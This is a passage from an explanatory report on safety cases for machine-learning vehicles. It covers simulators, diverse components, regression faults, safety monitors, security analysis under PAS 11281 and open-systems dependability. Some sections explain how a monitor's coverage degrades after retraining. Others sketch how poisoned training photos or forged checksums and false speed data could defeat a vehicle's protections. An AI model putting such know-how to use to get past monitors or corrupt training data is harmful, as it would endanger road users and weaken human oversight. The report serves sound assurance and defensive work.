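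A cart could therefore pass every simulated test and still stop without reason or miss an obstacle beside its front wheel. To use those passes in a safety case, engineers need a side claim that the simulator reproduces every feature of the real vehicle that matters to the result. A few hours with the real equipment refuted this claim. More simulated miles would not support it, because they would repeat the same omission.

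The simulator was useful in showing, as the laboratory tests did, that the camera's distance measurements varied widely, particularly for close objects, and that the calculation needed improvement. The laboratory also had distortions that ViViD did not, including the flat panels and the reduced distances. Ryan, Fletcher and Imai thought a good simulator might be the better choice in some cases, since a realistic physical test site is complex and expensive.

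### Trusting the test environment

The experiments were small, and Ryan, Fletcher and Imai give no detection rates or numbers of runs, so their results cannot show how often a vehicle like this would fail. The results are better evidence about the testing itself. Many of the problems cast doubt on the equipment and the simulator and had nothing to do with machine learning. The team concluded that it was unclear whether they could trust a test result even when it was the one they expected.

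The team recommends that developers specify what each kind of simulation is for, justify that choice, and establish how far they can trust the simulation environment and how far they need to. This includes checking how closely the simulated sensor data match reality and the quality of the software, which may not meet the standard expected for testing safety-critical systems. If engineers alter the vehicle's behaviour to fit the test, as they did with the distances in the laboratory, they should justify that too. They should also look for unexpected findings beyond a test's pass or fail result, which is how the team discovered the cart's braking rule.

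In a safety case, each of these recommendations becomes a side claim with its own evidence. For example, engineers could run the same 50 scenarios in the simulator and on a track, and compare the stopping distances. Agreement would support using the simulator for similar scenarios, but not for a type of obstacle absent from those 50. The recommendations do not set a required level of agreement. That level depends on how much trust the vehicle needs, which the cart's developers had not yet settled.

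Simulators have improved, but they still need to be justified. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates realistic traffic instead of relying on a fixed list of scenarios, partly because older simulators estimated real crash rates poorly. In about 6,000 test runs, the open-source driving system Autoware Universe crashed roughly 2,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. But for this measurement, the researchers bypassed the cameras and the recognition network, and gave the driving software the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. They were testing how it planned its route through traffic, so the fault that made YOLO detect a bed could not have appeared in this test either.

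## Diverse components, safety monitors and the effects of retraining

If designers cannot show that the golf cart's network detects every pedestrian, they can make the vehicle depend less on the network. If another component catches most of the network's mistakes, the safety case can rest on a weaker claim about the network.

Diversity means using differently built components for one task so that they are less likely to fail together. A safety monitor is a simpler component that watches a complex one and triggers a safe response when limits are crossed. Both are forms of defence in depth, in which several layers of protection could each prevent an accident.

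In their topic note on diversity for the TIGARS collection, Robin Bloomfield, Gareth Fletcher and Peter Popov call diversity a sound principle but warn engineers not to assume that diverse components fail independently. Two independent versions that each fail once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to respond, such as a pedestrian stepping out) would fail together once in a million. In the experiments the three cite, adding a second version reduced the failure rate by a factor of only 10 to 100 on average, so the pair would fail together once in every 10,000 to 100,000 demands.

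### Why separately written programs fail together

The best-known evidence comes from a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million more.

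Six of the programs never failed, and 17 others gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed at once.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Some overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The shared faults the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

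Critics objected that students are not professional programmers. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, adds that the missile problem may be close to a worst case. Its specification combines many conditions with "or", so one true condition can hide an error in another. The same inputs then expose hidden errors in several programs at once. But failures also coincided in experiments without this feature. In one NASA experiment, a set of three versions still failed a quarter as often as a single version.

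A theory by Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee explains the pattern. Some demands are harder than others, and if one programmer gets a demand wrong, the next is more likely to get it wrong too. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on demand x. The probability that a single program fails is then the average of θ, and the probability that two independently chosen programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus its variance. The variance is zero only if every demand is equally hard.

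| How difficulty is spread | One program fails | Both programs fail |
|---|---|---|
| All demands are equally hard | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A tenth of demands are hard, and each defeats 1 program in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A hundredth of demands are hard, and each defeats 1 program in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The Online Judge, a website where people from all over the world submit programs to solve set problems, later provided much larger samples. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) analysed 36,123 programs written for a single problem. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis at City, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), covered many more problems and found that pairing reliable programs reduced failures by a factor of about 100 on average. Unreliable programs failed almost independently,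 but two programs that each fail once in ten demands would still fail together once in a hundred. Contest programs are short and none of these were neural networks, so the factor of 100 is only a rough guide for a vehicle.

Van der Meulen also found that writing the two programs in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) added little benefit. This is a reason for caution about a TIGARS recommendation to use different machine-learning platforms, network structures and training data. Two networks built with different tools may still fail to recognise the same pedestrian, especially if they were trained on similar photographs.

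A different kind of sensor is more promising. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to components developed in different ways, which may find different demands hard. If the demands that are hard for one component are easy for the other, the two can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, a camera may miss a person in a dark coat at dusk, but a LiDAR may still detect them because it supplies its own light. Dense fog could affect both sensors.

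### Two channels that disagree

The golf cart had two diverse channels for measuring distance, the stereo camera and the LiDAR. Such a design needs an adjudicator, a rule or component that determines what to do when the channels disagree. With three channels it can take a majority vote, but with two, a disagreement shows only that at least one is wrong.

The cart's design favoured the LiDAR over the camera. If the LiDAR puts the vehicle ahead at 12 metres and the camera correctly puts it at four, the design favours the wrong distance even though the right one is available. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov point out that favouring the LiDAR gives up some of the benefit of diversity. How much this matters depends on how often the LiDAR is wrong while the camera is right, and they give no figures for the cart.

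The cart could instead act on whichever reading is more cautious. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that worked in a similar way, turning the signals red if its two programs gave different results. Such a system is dangerous only when both channels are wrong, and the 100-fold gain in van der Meulen's data is for pairs of this kind. However, the cart would make more unnecessary stops, about two an hour if each channel wrongly reports a close obstacle once an hour.

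The researchers also suggest using two different networks to recognise objects. It matters whether the networks make identical mistakes, as studies of character recognition found in the 1990s. If one network labels a car "bed" and the other labels it "fridge", the disagreement reveals a problem, but if both label it "bed", the adjudicator accepts the wrong label.

### Ensembles and the Donkey car

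An ensemble is a group of networks that work on the same problem and produce a joint answer. The TIGARS team tried an unusual kind on the Donkey radio-controlled model car. One network classified each camera image as showing a straight or a corner. The software then passed the image to one of two specialised networks, which chose the steering angle.

In tests on recorded data, this arrangement did significantly better than a single network, although the classifier sometimes sent an image to the wrong specialist. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov do not say how often this happened. An invented example shows why the rate matters. Suppose a single network steers badly on 5% of images, while each specialist does so on 2% of its own kind of image and 30% of the other kind. If the classifier is wrong 5% of the time, the arrangement steers badly on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30%, or 3.4%, of images. If the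 classifier is wrong more than about 11% of the time, the single network does better.

The specialists also do not check each other, because only one processes each image. Dividing the work by type of road may improve accuracy, but it provides no backup if the classifier or the chosen specialist fails.

Another TIGARS ensemble, built to tell normal network traffic from attacks, divided the work by difficulty. It used CICIDS2017, a public collection of traffic records. The first network gave each session a score between 0 (an attack) and 1 (normal). The researchers treated sessions with scores in the middle as difficult and trained a second network only on those. In use, a session goes to the second network only if its first score is in the middle, and further networks can be added in the same way.

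The researchers report that the ensemble has significant benefits over a single network. However, an attack that the first network confidently scores as normal never reaches the second. The ensemble therefore helps when the first network is unsure, and a safety case would need separate evidence about its confident mistakes.

### Regression faults

Using the same traffic data, the researchers found that retraining a network can introduce new errors. They trained a network on 40% of the data, retrained it with another 40% added, and tested both versions on the remaining 170,603 sessions. Accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 sessions that the earlier version had classified correctly. The researchers called these errors regression faults, after the software term for a repair that breaks something else.

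They note that 784 is less than 0.5% of the test sessions. It looks larger when compared with the errors that remained:

- Before retraining, 2.3% of the sessions were wrong, or about 3,920.
- Afterwards, 1% were wrong, or about 1,710.
- The 784 new errors therefore made up about 46% of what was left.
- The other 920 or so were old errors, so retraining had corrected about 3,000.

The retraining thus introduced roughly one new error for every four it corrected. But the researchers rounded the accuracy, and if "99%" means anything between 98.5% and 99.5%, new errors could make up 31% to 92% of the total.

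This still improves a network working alone if all errors are equally serious. In a diverse system, it also matters which of the network's errors the other component covers. Suppose a camera network misses 20 of 1,000 test pedestrians, a LiDAR misses ten, and only one pedestrian is missed by both. After retraining, the network misses only ten. If the LiDAR also misses four of those ten, the number that neither detects has risen from one to four, even though the network makes half as many errors as before.

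Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov did not test whether this happens with a real camera and LiDAR, but they say their results do not rule it out. They found regression faults within ensembles too, even though retraining improved the ensembles on average. They knew of no theory that guarantees the benefits of retraining will outweigh such faults. Engineers can look for the problem by keeping a list of the scenes that the LiDAR misses and checking those separately after every retraining, though this would work only for scenes they have already collected.

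### Negative flips in newer models

Researchers who study model updates call this a negative flip and usually measure it as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. That share was about 0.5% for the traffic network, but it can be much higher when developers replace a whole model.

Sheng and Lu (2026) compared six pairs of older and newer language models in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*. Every newer model was more accurate on average, by 4 to 29 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, each older model solved 43 to 125 of the problems analysed, but its newer counterpart failed on 10 to 17 of these, so each update lost at least 8% of the correct answers.

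It would help if a vehicle could detect a likely flip as it happened. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signs, including how confident the new model was and how much its output differed from the old model's. None worked best for every task and every update. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In the three cases they highlight, this gave a clear overall gain only once, of 1.8 percentage points. The gains were limited because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one could answer.

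Low confidence is also an incomplete warning because answers the old model gave with high confidence can flip, as Ricci, Biondi and colleagues note in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025). They also report that flips are most likely when developers add new categories. For instance, a developer who taught YOLO to recognise wheelchairs would have particular reason to check that it still recognised people who don't use them.

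Developers can reduce flips during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes one method, which treats the update as an optimisation problem and limits the rate of negative flips, possibly to zero. In practice, developers relax this limit and train the new model partly to imitate the old one. Even a rate of zero on the test data would not guarantee zero flips on new scenes. The limit also treats all flips equally unless developers give extra weight to the scenes in which the other sensor fails.

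### Safety monitors

A diverse component does the same job as the network, whereas a safety monitor has an easier one. It only has to recognise that the vehicle is getting close to danger and then do something simple, such as braking. Engineers can build it from conventional software and verify it in the usual way. The first topic note, in the collection by Bloomfield and colleagues, adapts a design from a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft. It describes three kinds of monitor:

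- **Environment monitors** look for conditions in which the network performs badly, such as bad weather.
- **Health monitors** look for signs of trouble inside the network, such as unusual patterns of activity.
- **Behaviour monitors** check whether the network's inputs and outputs stay within specified limits.

If a monitor raises an alarm, a recovery function takes over. It may rely on other sensors and drive more slowly, or move the vehicle to a safer position. If all the sensors fail, it needs an "eyes closed" strategy. The simplest such strategy is to slow down and stop.

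The authors consider a monitor's feasibility by asking whether engineers can define a region of operation that is safe, still lets the vehicle do its job, and is easier to assure than the network. They also ask whether the system can detect that the vehicle is leaving this region and act on it.

A monitor could brake whenever the LiDAR detects anything in the cart's path within ten metres. Engineers can specify this rule without defining a pedestrian, which avoids the problem that prevented formal verification. The cart could also stop within ten metres from 15 km/h, based on the figures used earlier for the hospital shuttle. But it would stop for every hedge on a sharp bend, so the ten-metre region might be safe but useless. At 5 km/h, with the same brakes and delays, the cart would need only about two metres to stop and could get round most bends. Whether a monitor is feasible therefore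 depends on how and where people will use the vehicle.

The second question arose with the cart's real monitor in the laboratory. The LiDAR could not reliably detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, so the monitor did not always get the information its simple rule needed.

Some researchers train the monitor as well. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) describes a monitor that takes the same inputs as the network and predicts how risky the network's output is. Such a monitor may catch problems that no simple rule covers, but it loses much of the advantage in assurance, because its rule isn't written down either and a picture that causes the network to make an error may do the same to the monitor.

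A monitor's value also depends on how much it restricts the vehicle. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures: how much safer the monitor makes the system, how much hazard remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability. A monitor that never let the vehicle move would score perfectly on the first two. The safety gain can be negative, for example if needless braking causes rear-end collisions.

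### When more training makes a monitor less useful

If a monitor worked equally well with every version of a network, testing would be much easier. Suppose the driving software creates a dangerous situation once every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor fails to deal with one in 100 of these situations. The vehicle would then crash once every million kilometres, but engineers could measure the two rates separately with far less driving. After an update, they would need to measure only the first rate again.

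Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, showed that this shortcut can fail. They trained a network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions, C1 to C5, at successive stages of training. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used conventional software and a LiDAR to brake before a collision. Each version first drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, and each drive ended when the car crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the drives and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

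| Traffic and version | Crashes per km, no monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, C2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal, C5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles, C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles, C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 when driving alone but 18% more often with the monitor. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with C2 also applied to C5 would have underestimated C5's crash rate by 39%, averaged over all the traffic conditions.

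The figures for normal traffic help to explain this. Over 100 kilometres, C2 would have caused 50 crashes, of which the monitor would have prevented 38. C5 would have caused 29, of which the monitor would have prevented about 17. The extra training reduced crashes by 21, but nearly all of the reduction was in the kind that the monitor could already prevent, so the number it could not prevent stayed at about 12.

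The monitor still made every version safer, although in the simulation it could only prevent crashes, not cause them. The monitored car also improved from C1 to C5 in all four traffic conditions. The cars were extremely unsafe by real standards, and without the monitor they crashed about once every kilometre or two in most cases. Terrosi and colleagues therefore do not offer their numbers as estimates for real vehicles. The experiment does show that a safety case cannot simply assume the effect is absent, though they say it cannot show whether the effect is common or rare.

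Training can also make a monitor more useful. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that researchers trained a language model to make its written reasoning more informative, and that monitors reading this reasoning then predicted more accurately whether the model's answers would be safe.

In CAE terms, reusing an old coverage figure is a substitution, with a side claim that the new network leaves the monitor to handle the same mix of dangerous situations as the old one did. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers need to assess the network and monitor together after every change to the network. This is much more work than testing them separately, and for a car that must almost never crash, it again requires too many test miles.

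## Applying a security code of practice to the cart

Two different sensors protect the golf cart only if they rarely miss the same obstacle. Even if they seldom do so by chance, an attacker can make them fail together, so a safety case that considers only accidents is incomplete. Security-informed safety analysis counts deliberate attack among the causes of hazards. Adelard's staff wrote a British code of practice on it, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2018), usually called PAS 11281. The TIGARS team tried the code on the cart.

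### How attack changes a safety case

Suppose the camera and the LiDAR each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and both miss the same obstacle only once in 50,000. If both sensors send their readings over one internal network, an attacker with access to it can alter both sets of readings at once. The one-in-50,000 figure covers only accidental misses, so it can't be used to estimate how often such an attack will happen.

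The attacker may not need to deceive the sensors. In their security note for the TIGARS collection of topic notes, Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and Gareth Fletcher point out that someone could send false data to the software that sets the cart's target speed. The cart could then hit an obstacle that the LiDAR had detected correctly.

According to BSI, attacks typically don't create new kinds of hazard, but they make credible some combinations of failures that engineers would otherwise dismiss. For example, the brakes are very unlikely to fail by chance just as the vehicle accelerates by itself, but an attacker could cause both. An extra sensor can also give attackers another way in, which reduces the net gain in safety.

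Some ordinary safety measures offer little protection against attackers. For example, a checksum is a number calculated from a message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect accidental corruption. An attacker who knows the calculation can change the message and supply a matching checksum.

Threats also change after deployment. An attack that once took a criminal group several weeks may later be packaged as a tool that a novice can run, so the risk can rise even if the vehicle does not change. BSI therefore recommends that organisations review their assurance cases every year, and more often where threats change rapidly.

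In a 2013 paper, Bloomfield, Kateryna Netkachova and Robert Stroud worked through the consequences for an outline CAE case, using a device such as a medical infusion pump. The hazards stayed the same, but the case now had to describe the likely attackers explicitly. The claim that the device would remain safe had to cover malicious events, which might shorten the equipment's useful life. The three also added a claim that the device does not leak information that would help an attacker.

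Safety and security requirements can conflict, too. A door that stays locked when its lock fails keeps intruders out but traps people in a fire.

### PAS 11281 and its claims

A publicly available specification (PAS) is a fast-track document without the status of a full British Standard. PAS 11281 makes recommendations, and an organisation that claims to comply should be able to justify any departure from them.

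The drafting team built the code of practice with CAE. According to BSI, the team started from the claim that people have good reason to trust connected vehicles and everything that supports them, from roadside equipment to garages, to stay acceptably safe and resilient despite security problems. They divided this claim into subclaims, derived recommendations from those, and compared the result with existing guidance from the car, rail and nuclear industries.

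Bloomfield and three co-authors published a sketch of the structure in 2018, with claims about the organisation, its assets and skills, the development process, the assurance case, the product's future behaviour and the confidence of outsiders. They did not match these claims one by one to the code's six groups of clauses. The right-hand column below shows one way to connect the groups to a case for the cart.

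| Group of clauses | One of its recommendations | Claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Security policy, organisation and culture | A board member or equivalent is responsible for the policy | The organisation can deliver a trustworthy cart |
| Security-aware development process | The risk assessment covers technical, social, physical and supply-chain attacks | The developers know which attacks could make the cart unsafe |
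| Maintaining effective defences | The organisation verifies that updates are genuine | Updates do not make the cart unsafe |
| Incident management | Staff assess a suspicious event within 24 hours | Someone notices an attack and deals with it |
| Secure and safe design | Safety does not depend on any single component | One compromised component cannot cause a collision |
| Contributing to a safe and secure world | The organisation tells others about weaknesses in their products | The cart does not endanger the wider transport system |

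Most of the recommendations describe outcomes, so engineers still need evidence that they have achieved them. The cart would not meet the recommendation in the fifth row, because the LiDAR is its only sensor in the camera's blind spot.

### One step of the risk assessment

Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher set out a seven-step risk assessment:

1. Describe the system, its surroundings and the decisions that the assessment will support.
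2. Collect existing analyses and decide which threats to consider.
3. Resolve conflicts between safety requirements and security policies.
4. Search the architecture for hazards, their causes and consequences, and existing protections.
5. Develop specific attack scenarios from the results.
6. Rank the scenarios by the capability they require and the harm they could do.
7. Review the defences, uncertainties and assumptions about threats, and add protection where necessary.

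The team carried out only step 4 on the cart. That step could identify what might go wrong, but not which attacks deserved the most attention or whether the remaining risk was tolerable. The team did decide to consider attackers with sophisticated skills and expert knowledge of the cart, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it.

### The security-informed Hazop

For step 4 the team used a hazard and operability study (Hazop). The participants take a diagram of the design and apply a list of guidewords, such as "no" or "late", to each flow of data, which helps them think of deviations they might otherwise miss. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what harm could follow and what would prevent that harm.

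In the security-informed form, security experts join the safety engineers, the possible causes include malicious acts, and extra guidewords usually cover security. For the cart, the team kept the standard guidewords but added malicious causes. It focused on three interfaces around the object-detection software and the software that combines information from different sensors.

The topic note gives one row of the results as an example:

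| Part of the analysis | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guideword | No action (data flow) |
| Deviation | No image from the camera |
| Causes | Hardware failure, or tampering with the lens |
| Hazard | The cart makes unnecessary safety stops |
| Protections | Cross-check with the LiDAR, and checks before each test |
| Recommendations | Diagnostics for a failed camera feed and for poor image quality |

The cart makes an emergency stop if its adaptive cruise control fails. A single stop may protect the passengers, but stopping often or in the middle of a junction is itself a hazard.

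The two causes need different diagnostics. A broken cable stops the camera feed, so a check that the feed is live will detect it. If someone tapes over the lens, the camera keeps sending pictures, but they are black, and only the check on image quality can detect the problem. A check before departure would not detect tape applied later at a passenger stop.

The operator can use the diagnostics to find out why the cart has stopped, but neither restores the view, so the attack still stops the cart. The cart might be able to crawl to a safer place using the LiDAR alone, provided the designers could justify relying on it.

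Attacks also make the hazard's likelihood much harder to estimate. If the camera hardware fails once every 10,000 hours and the cart spends 2% of its time in junctions, a failure will stop it in a junction about once every 500,000 hours. An attacker who can trigger the emergency brake remotely can wait until the cart reaches a junction. For this reason, BSI suggests that designers might set a level of attacker capability that the system must withstand, and rely on recovery and incident management against more capable attackers.

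The Hazop can also miss risks, because it examines only the connections on the diagram. Someone who plugs a device into a vehicle's diagnostic port creates a connection that may not be there. BSI recommends that risk assessments allow for unknown connections, so a team would have to add such connections to the diagram deliberately.

Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher concluded that attacks on the learned components were credible if an attacker could modify their inputs or outputs, and that the cart needed more alarms and monitoring. They report no attempted attacks, so this conclusion rests on expert judgement. The target speed example shows that the conventional software was vulnerable too.

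### Partial adoption and the cost of waiting

The team found that the cart's developers had done only preliminary work on security and expected to treat it more rigorously as the project matured. The team also judged that PAS 11281 would be challenging for industry.

In the 2019 article, Bloomfield and colleagues advise developers to consider a partial, project-specific version of the code that can grow with the product. The topic note, however, recommends applying the code systematically and considering partial adoption only if the project lacks defined processes or the necessary information.

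This advice is in tension with the researchers' own warning about the innovation lifecycle, that developers who discover their requirements late may end up with a product nobody can deploy. Developers can heed both by starting with the measures that would be hardest to add later, but the researchers do not suggest an order.

The internal network is one example of what to settle early. BSI says that dividing it into trusted and untrusted parts is probably the best way to secure a vehicle's internal messages, but that this is not easy to retrofit. The cart used a CAN bus, a common type of vehicle network whose packets carry only eight bytes. A typical digital signature takes 64 bytes, so signing each packet would require eight more packets. Developers can't simply add signatures once they have chosen the wiring and message timings.

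By contrast, a plan for handling incidents can probably wait until the cart is about to carry passengers. A team under pressure may well make the mistake of writing policies first, because they take little effort, and leaving the network until it is too late to change.

The code allows organisations to omit measures that would be disproportionate, provided they record why. If the developers left out a measure because the cart would run only on a private estate, they could use that record to see what to reconsider before selling the cart to a city.

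### Where the network and its data came from

The cart's safety also depends on people outside its development team. YOLO is open source, and it could label objects as beds and fridges, so its training pictures evidently came from a general collection. Some of these people chose and labelled the pictures, and others wrote the tools used to train the network on them.

Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher list four supply-chain issues specific to machine learning: suppliers of systems that use it, training data, open-source models and software, and complex tool chains. They provide no method for dealing with these issues.

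PAS 11281 covers part of this gap. It recommends that organisations take reasonable steps to confirm that components are authentic, look for hidden functions in the software they buy, and assess every development tool as a possible route for attack. None of its clauses deals specifically with training data. PAS 11281 also relies heavily on contracts and audits, which are of little use when the supplier is a group of volunteers who published their work for free.

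An attacker could add 200 photographs of people with yellow umbrellas, all labelled "road", to a public collection. A network trained on that collection might then fail to detect such people. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they included a yellow umbrella, and static analysis would find nothing wrong because the program is unchanged.

A digital signature can show that the network on the cart is the one its supplier released. This supports a claim in the 2013 outline that the supply chain delivers a device equivalent to the one evaluated. The signature does not show whether anyone tampered with the training data, so engineers would also need a record of where the pictures came from and who labelled them.

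Evidence also has a supply chain, and the 2013 paper warns that a compromised tool might insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report a fault. A clean report from a code analyser therefore needs a side claim that nobody has tampered with the analyser.

### The rules in 2026

Car makers now have a legal duty to address cybersecurity. Stroud (2026) explains in *PAS 11281* that UN Regulation 155 took effect in January 2021. In the EU, it became mandatory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. Manufacturers must assess a broad range of cyber threats and protect each vehicle type against the risks they identify. An experimental cart on a private estate would probably not need approval under the regulation.

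The international standard ISO/SAE 21434, published in August 2021, gives a general framework for managing such risks. It considers financial loss, disruption and privacy as well as safety, but Stroud notes that it gives no guidance on specific protections. PAS 11281 considers only safety, but it gives more specific advice and covers more than the vehicle. Stroud helped to write the PAS, so he is not a neutral judge of its value.

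The UN regulation and the ISO standard thus treat safety as one of several things that an attack can harm. The regulation's link to PAS 11281 is weak. Stroud quotes three passages from a UN document on interpreting the regulation. They suggest that manufacturers "may" use the PAS to consider safety and security together or to justify design decisions. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted that document, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2020), but the wording leaves use of the PAS optional.

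BSI has since revised the code, and its *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026) describes the new edition as an update to align it with other standards for connected and automated vehicles. The revision aims more explicitly to integrate security into the management of safety risks. Under the draft scope in BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2025), security management broadly identifies threats, weaknesses and possible protections, while safety management assesses the consequences and manages the safety risk. Each may inform the other. The draft covers computer vision that reads road signs, but excludes the security of the networks that carry messages to the vehicle.

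Engineers must still combine the results of this divided work in one argument. In March 2025, guidance from the Safety-Critical Systems Club noted that some standards already required safety and security to interact, but that little advice existed on how to structure a joint case. The guidance offered a framework for one. Without a joint case, the safety engineers may assume that every brake command arrives unaltered, while the security engineers treat the network carrying those commands as open to attack.

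## A delivery service analysed against the open systems standard

A safety case can go out of date when new kinds of attack appear, suppliers replace components, towns change road layouts, or people use vehicles in ways the designers did not expect. Suppose a case depends on ten assumptions about such things, each with a 95% chance of staying true for a year. If the assumptions fail independently, there is about a 60% chance that all ten still hold after one year, and about a 21% chance after three.

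Engineers can test today's golf cart, but not the version that will be running in three years, because nobody knows what it will contain. Makoto Takeyama and Yoshiki Kinoshita of Kanagawa University address this problem in the TIGARS collection by Bloomfield and colleagues. They use "OK in future" for the claim that a deployed system will continue to perform as required. They argue that this is a claim about the system's life cycle, meaning how people develop, operate, update and eventually retire it.

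Learned components make the claim harder to support. A supplier may update a network without the vehicle's developers knowing the effects, which can include regression faults. A network that keeps learning in use can also change without the developers doing anything. Takeyama and Kinoshita conclude that failures are inevitable even after the best conventional safety work, so an organisation should establish in advance how it will respond to them and improve afterwards.

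### IEC 62853 and its four process views

They recommend IEC 62853, *Open systems dependability*, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2018. Dependability is the ability to perform as and when required. An open system is one whose boundaries, functions and structure change over time, and which different people describe differently. Most systems are open to some degree, and the term applies when the openness matters to the question being asked. The golf cart's openness hardly matters when engineers measure its braking distance, but it matters a great deal when they ask whether the cart will be safe in five years.

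The standard builds on another, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, which divides the work of a system's life into 30 processes, such as verification and maintenance. A process view collects the tasks that serve one concern from wherever they occur in those processes. IEC 62853 has four:

- **Consensus building** establishes a common understanding and explicit agreements about the system, and keeps them up to date.
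- **Accountability achievement** settles in advance what follows if someone breaks an agreement, including who must provide a remedy.
- **Failure response** keeps the service going as far as possible and limits the harm.
- **Change accommodation** keeps the system fit for its purpose as requirements, surroundings and aims change.

The four depend on one another. If a delivery vehicle damages a gate, failure response deals with the vehicle and the parcel, and provides the facts that accountability requires. It also triggers change accommodation, to stop the same thing from happening again. A change to the vehicle or its route may then require a new agreement.

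IEC also expects people to act beyond their written agreements, because no agreement can cover everything that might happen to an open system. It advises organisations to start from functions instead of causes. An organisation identifies its key functions, considers the consequences of losing them, and arranges a quick recovery or a substitute. A parcel company can therefore plan for a stopped vehicle without first listing every reason it might stop.

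Accountability has an unusually large role in the standard. Kinoshita led the project that drafted it. In *開放系総合信頼性の標準化*, Kinoshita, Takeyama and colleagues (2019) argue that nobody can fully guarantee a required property, and that it will normally fail at some point. They therefore treat accountability as the ultimate basis of dependability. The accountable people must, as arranged beforehand, explain the failure, compensate those it harmed and make improvements.

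This accountability gives companies a reason to take care and the public a reason to accept a new service. But compensation after a collision does not make the collision less likely, so accountability cannot replace evidence that a vehicle detects pedestrians. Kinoshita and colleagues accept this and assume thorough conventional assurance as a starting point. They also report an objection that the standard, unlike traditional failure analysis, sets no quantitative criteria. They answered that the standard is meant partly for properties nobody knows how to quantify, and they admit that this has not persuaded everyone.

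### When a vehicle stops safely but the service is still unsafe

Yutaka Matsubara of Nagoya University and Robin Bloomfield of Adelard applied the open systems standard to a fictional driverless parcel service. They studied a service because the main car safety standards cover only the vehicle. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO/PAS 21448 covers driver misuse and the limits of sensors and AI components.

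Suppose a delivery van's computer fails on a fast road and the van pulls onto the hard shoulder. Another vehicle may hit it there, and the parcel may contain medicine that somebody needs that evening, even though the van has reached a safe state by the usual vehicle-level test. Matsubara and Bloomfield argue that the service must arrange another vehicle, recover the first one quickly, and tell users, managers and maintenance staff what happened. If the risk of a second accident is constant from minute to minute, then without any change to the van, recovering it in 20 minutes instead of three hours reduces that risk by almost 90%.

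They define resilience as the service's ability to adapt to internal and external changes, so that it keeps working as far as possible or recovers as fast as possible. Engineers can often design for threats they have foreseen, but events outside the design assumptions are much harder to handle. A recovery plan is valuable partly because it can help with both.

### From eight specifications to a functional model

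In the fictional service, a sender loads a parcel into a vehicle and requests delivery by smartphone. The vehicle drives itself to the destination, where the recipient unloads the parcel. Eight initial specifications covered these steps and the response to a failed delivery. The vehicle would report the failure to the recipient and the operations department. Operations would then restart the vehicle's control system or send another vehicle. If the cause was serious, operations would ask the development department to correct it.

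The researchers drew the service as a network of functions using the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM). A function in FRAM can have six aspects. For "drive to the destination", they might be:

| Aspect | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Input | An order to start |
| Output | A report of arrival |
| Precondition | Someone has loaded the parcel |
| Resource | A charged battery |
| Control | The operator's instructions |
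| Time | The delivery deadline |

Lines connect the output of one function to the aspects of others. Nomoto, Michiura and colleagues explain in *New Safety Engineering using FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* that interacting functions can absorb a disturbance or amplify it until it threatens safety. For example, a recipient being ten minutes late is harmless by itself. But if the waiting vehicle blocks a narrow street and two more deliveries queue behind it, an ambulance may not get through, even though every function has worked within its normal range.

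The model also showed who was responsible for each function, and drawing it revealed that the initial specifications lacked several important ones.

#### Adding hazard prompts to the model

A FRAM diagram shows how functions interact but provides no established way of finding hazards. To find them, Matsubara's group borrowed from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands and feedback between a controller and what it controls. Analysts ask what happens if a command is missing, is given when it should not be, comes too early or late, or lasts for the wrong length of time. *FRAM/STPA* (Toda, Matsubara and Takada, 2018) applies these questions to every aspect of every function.

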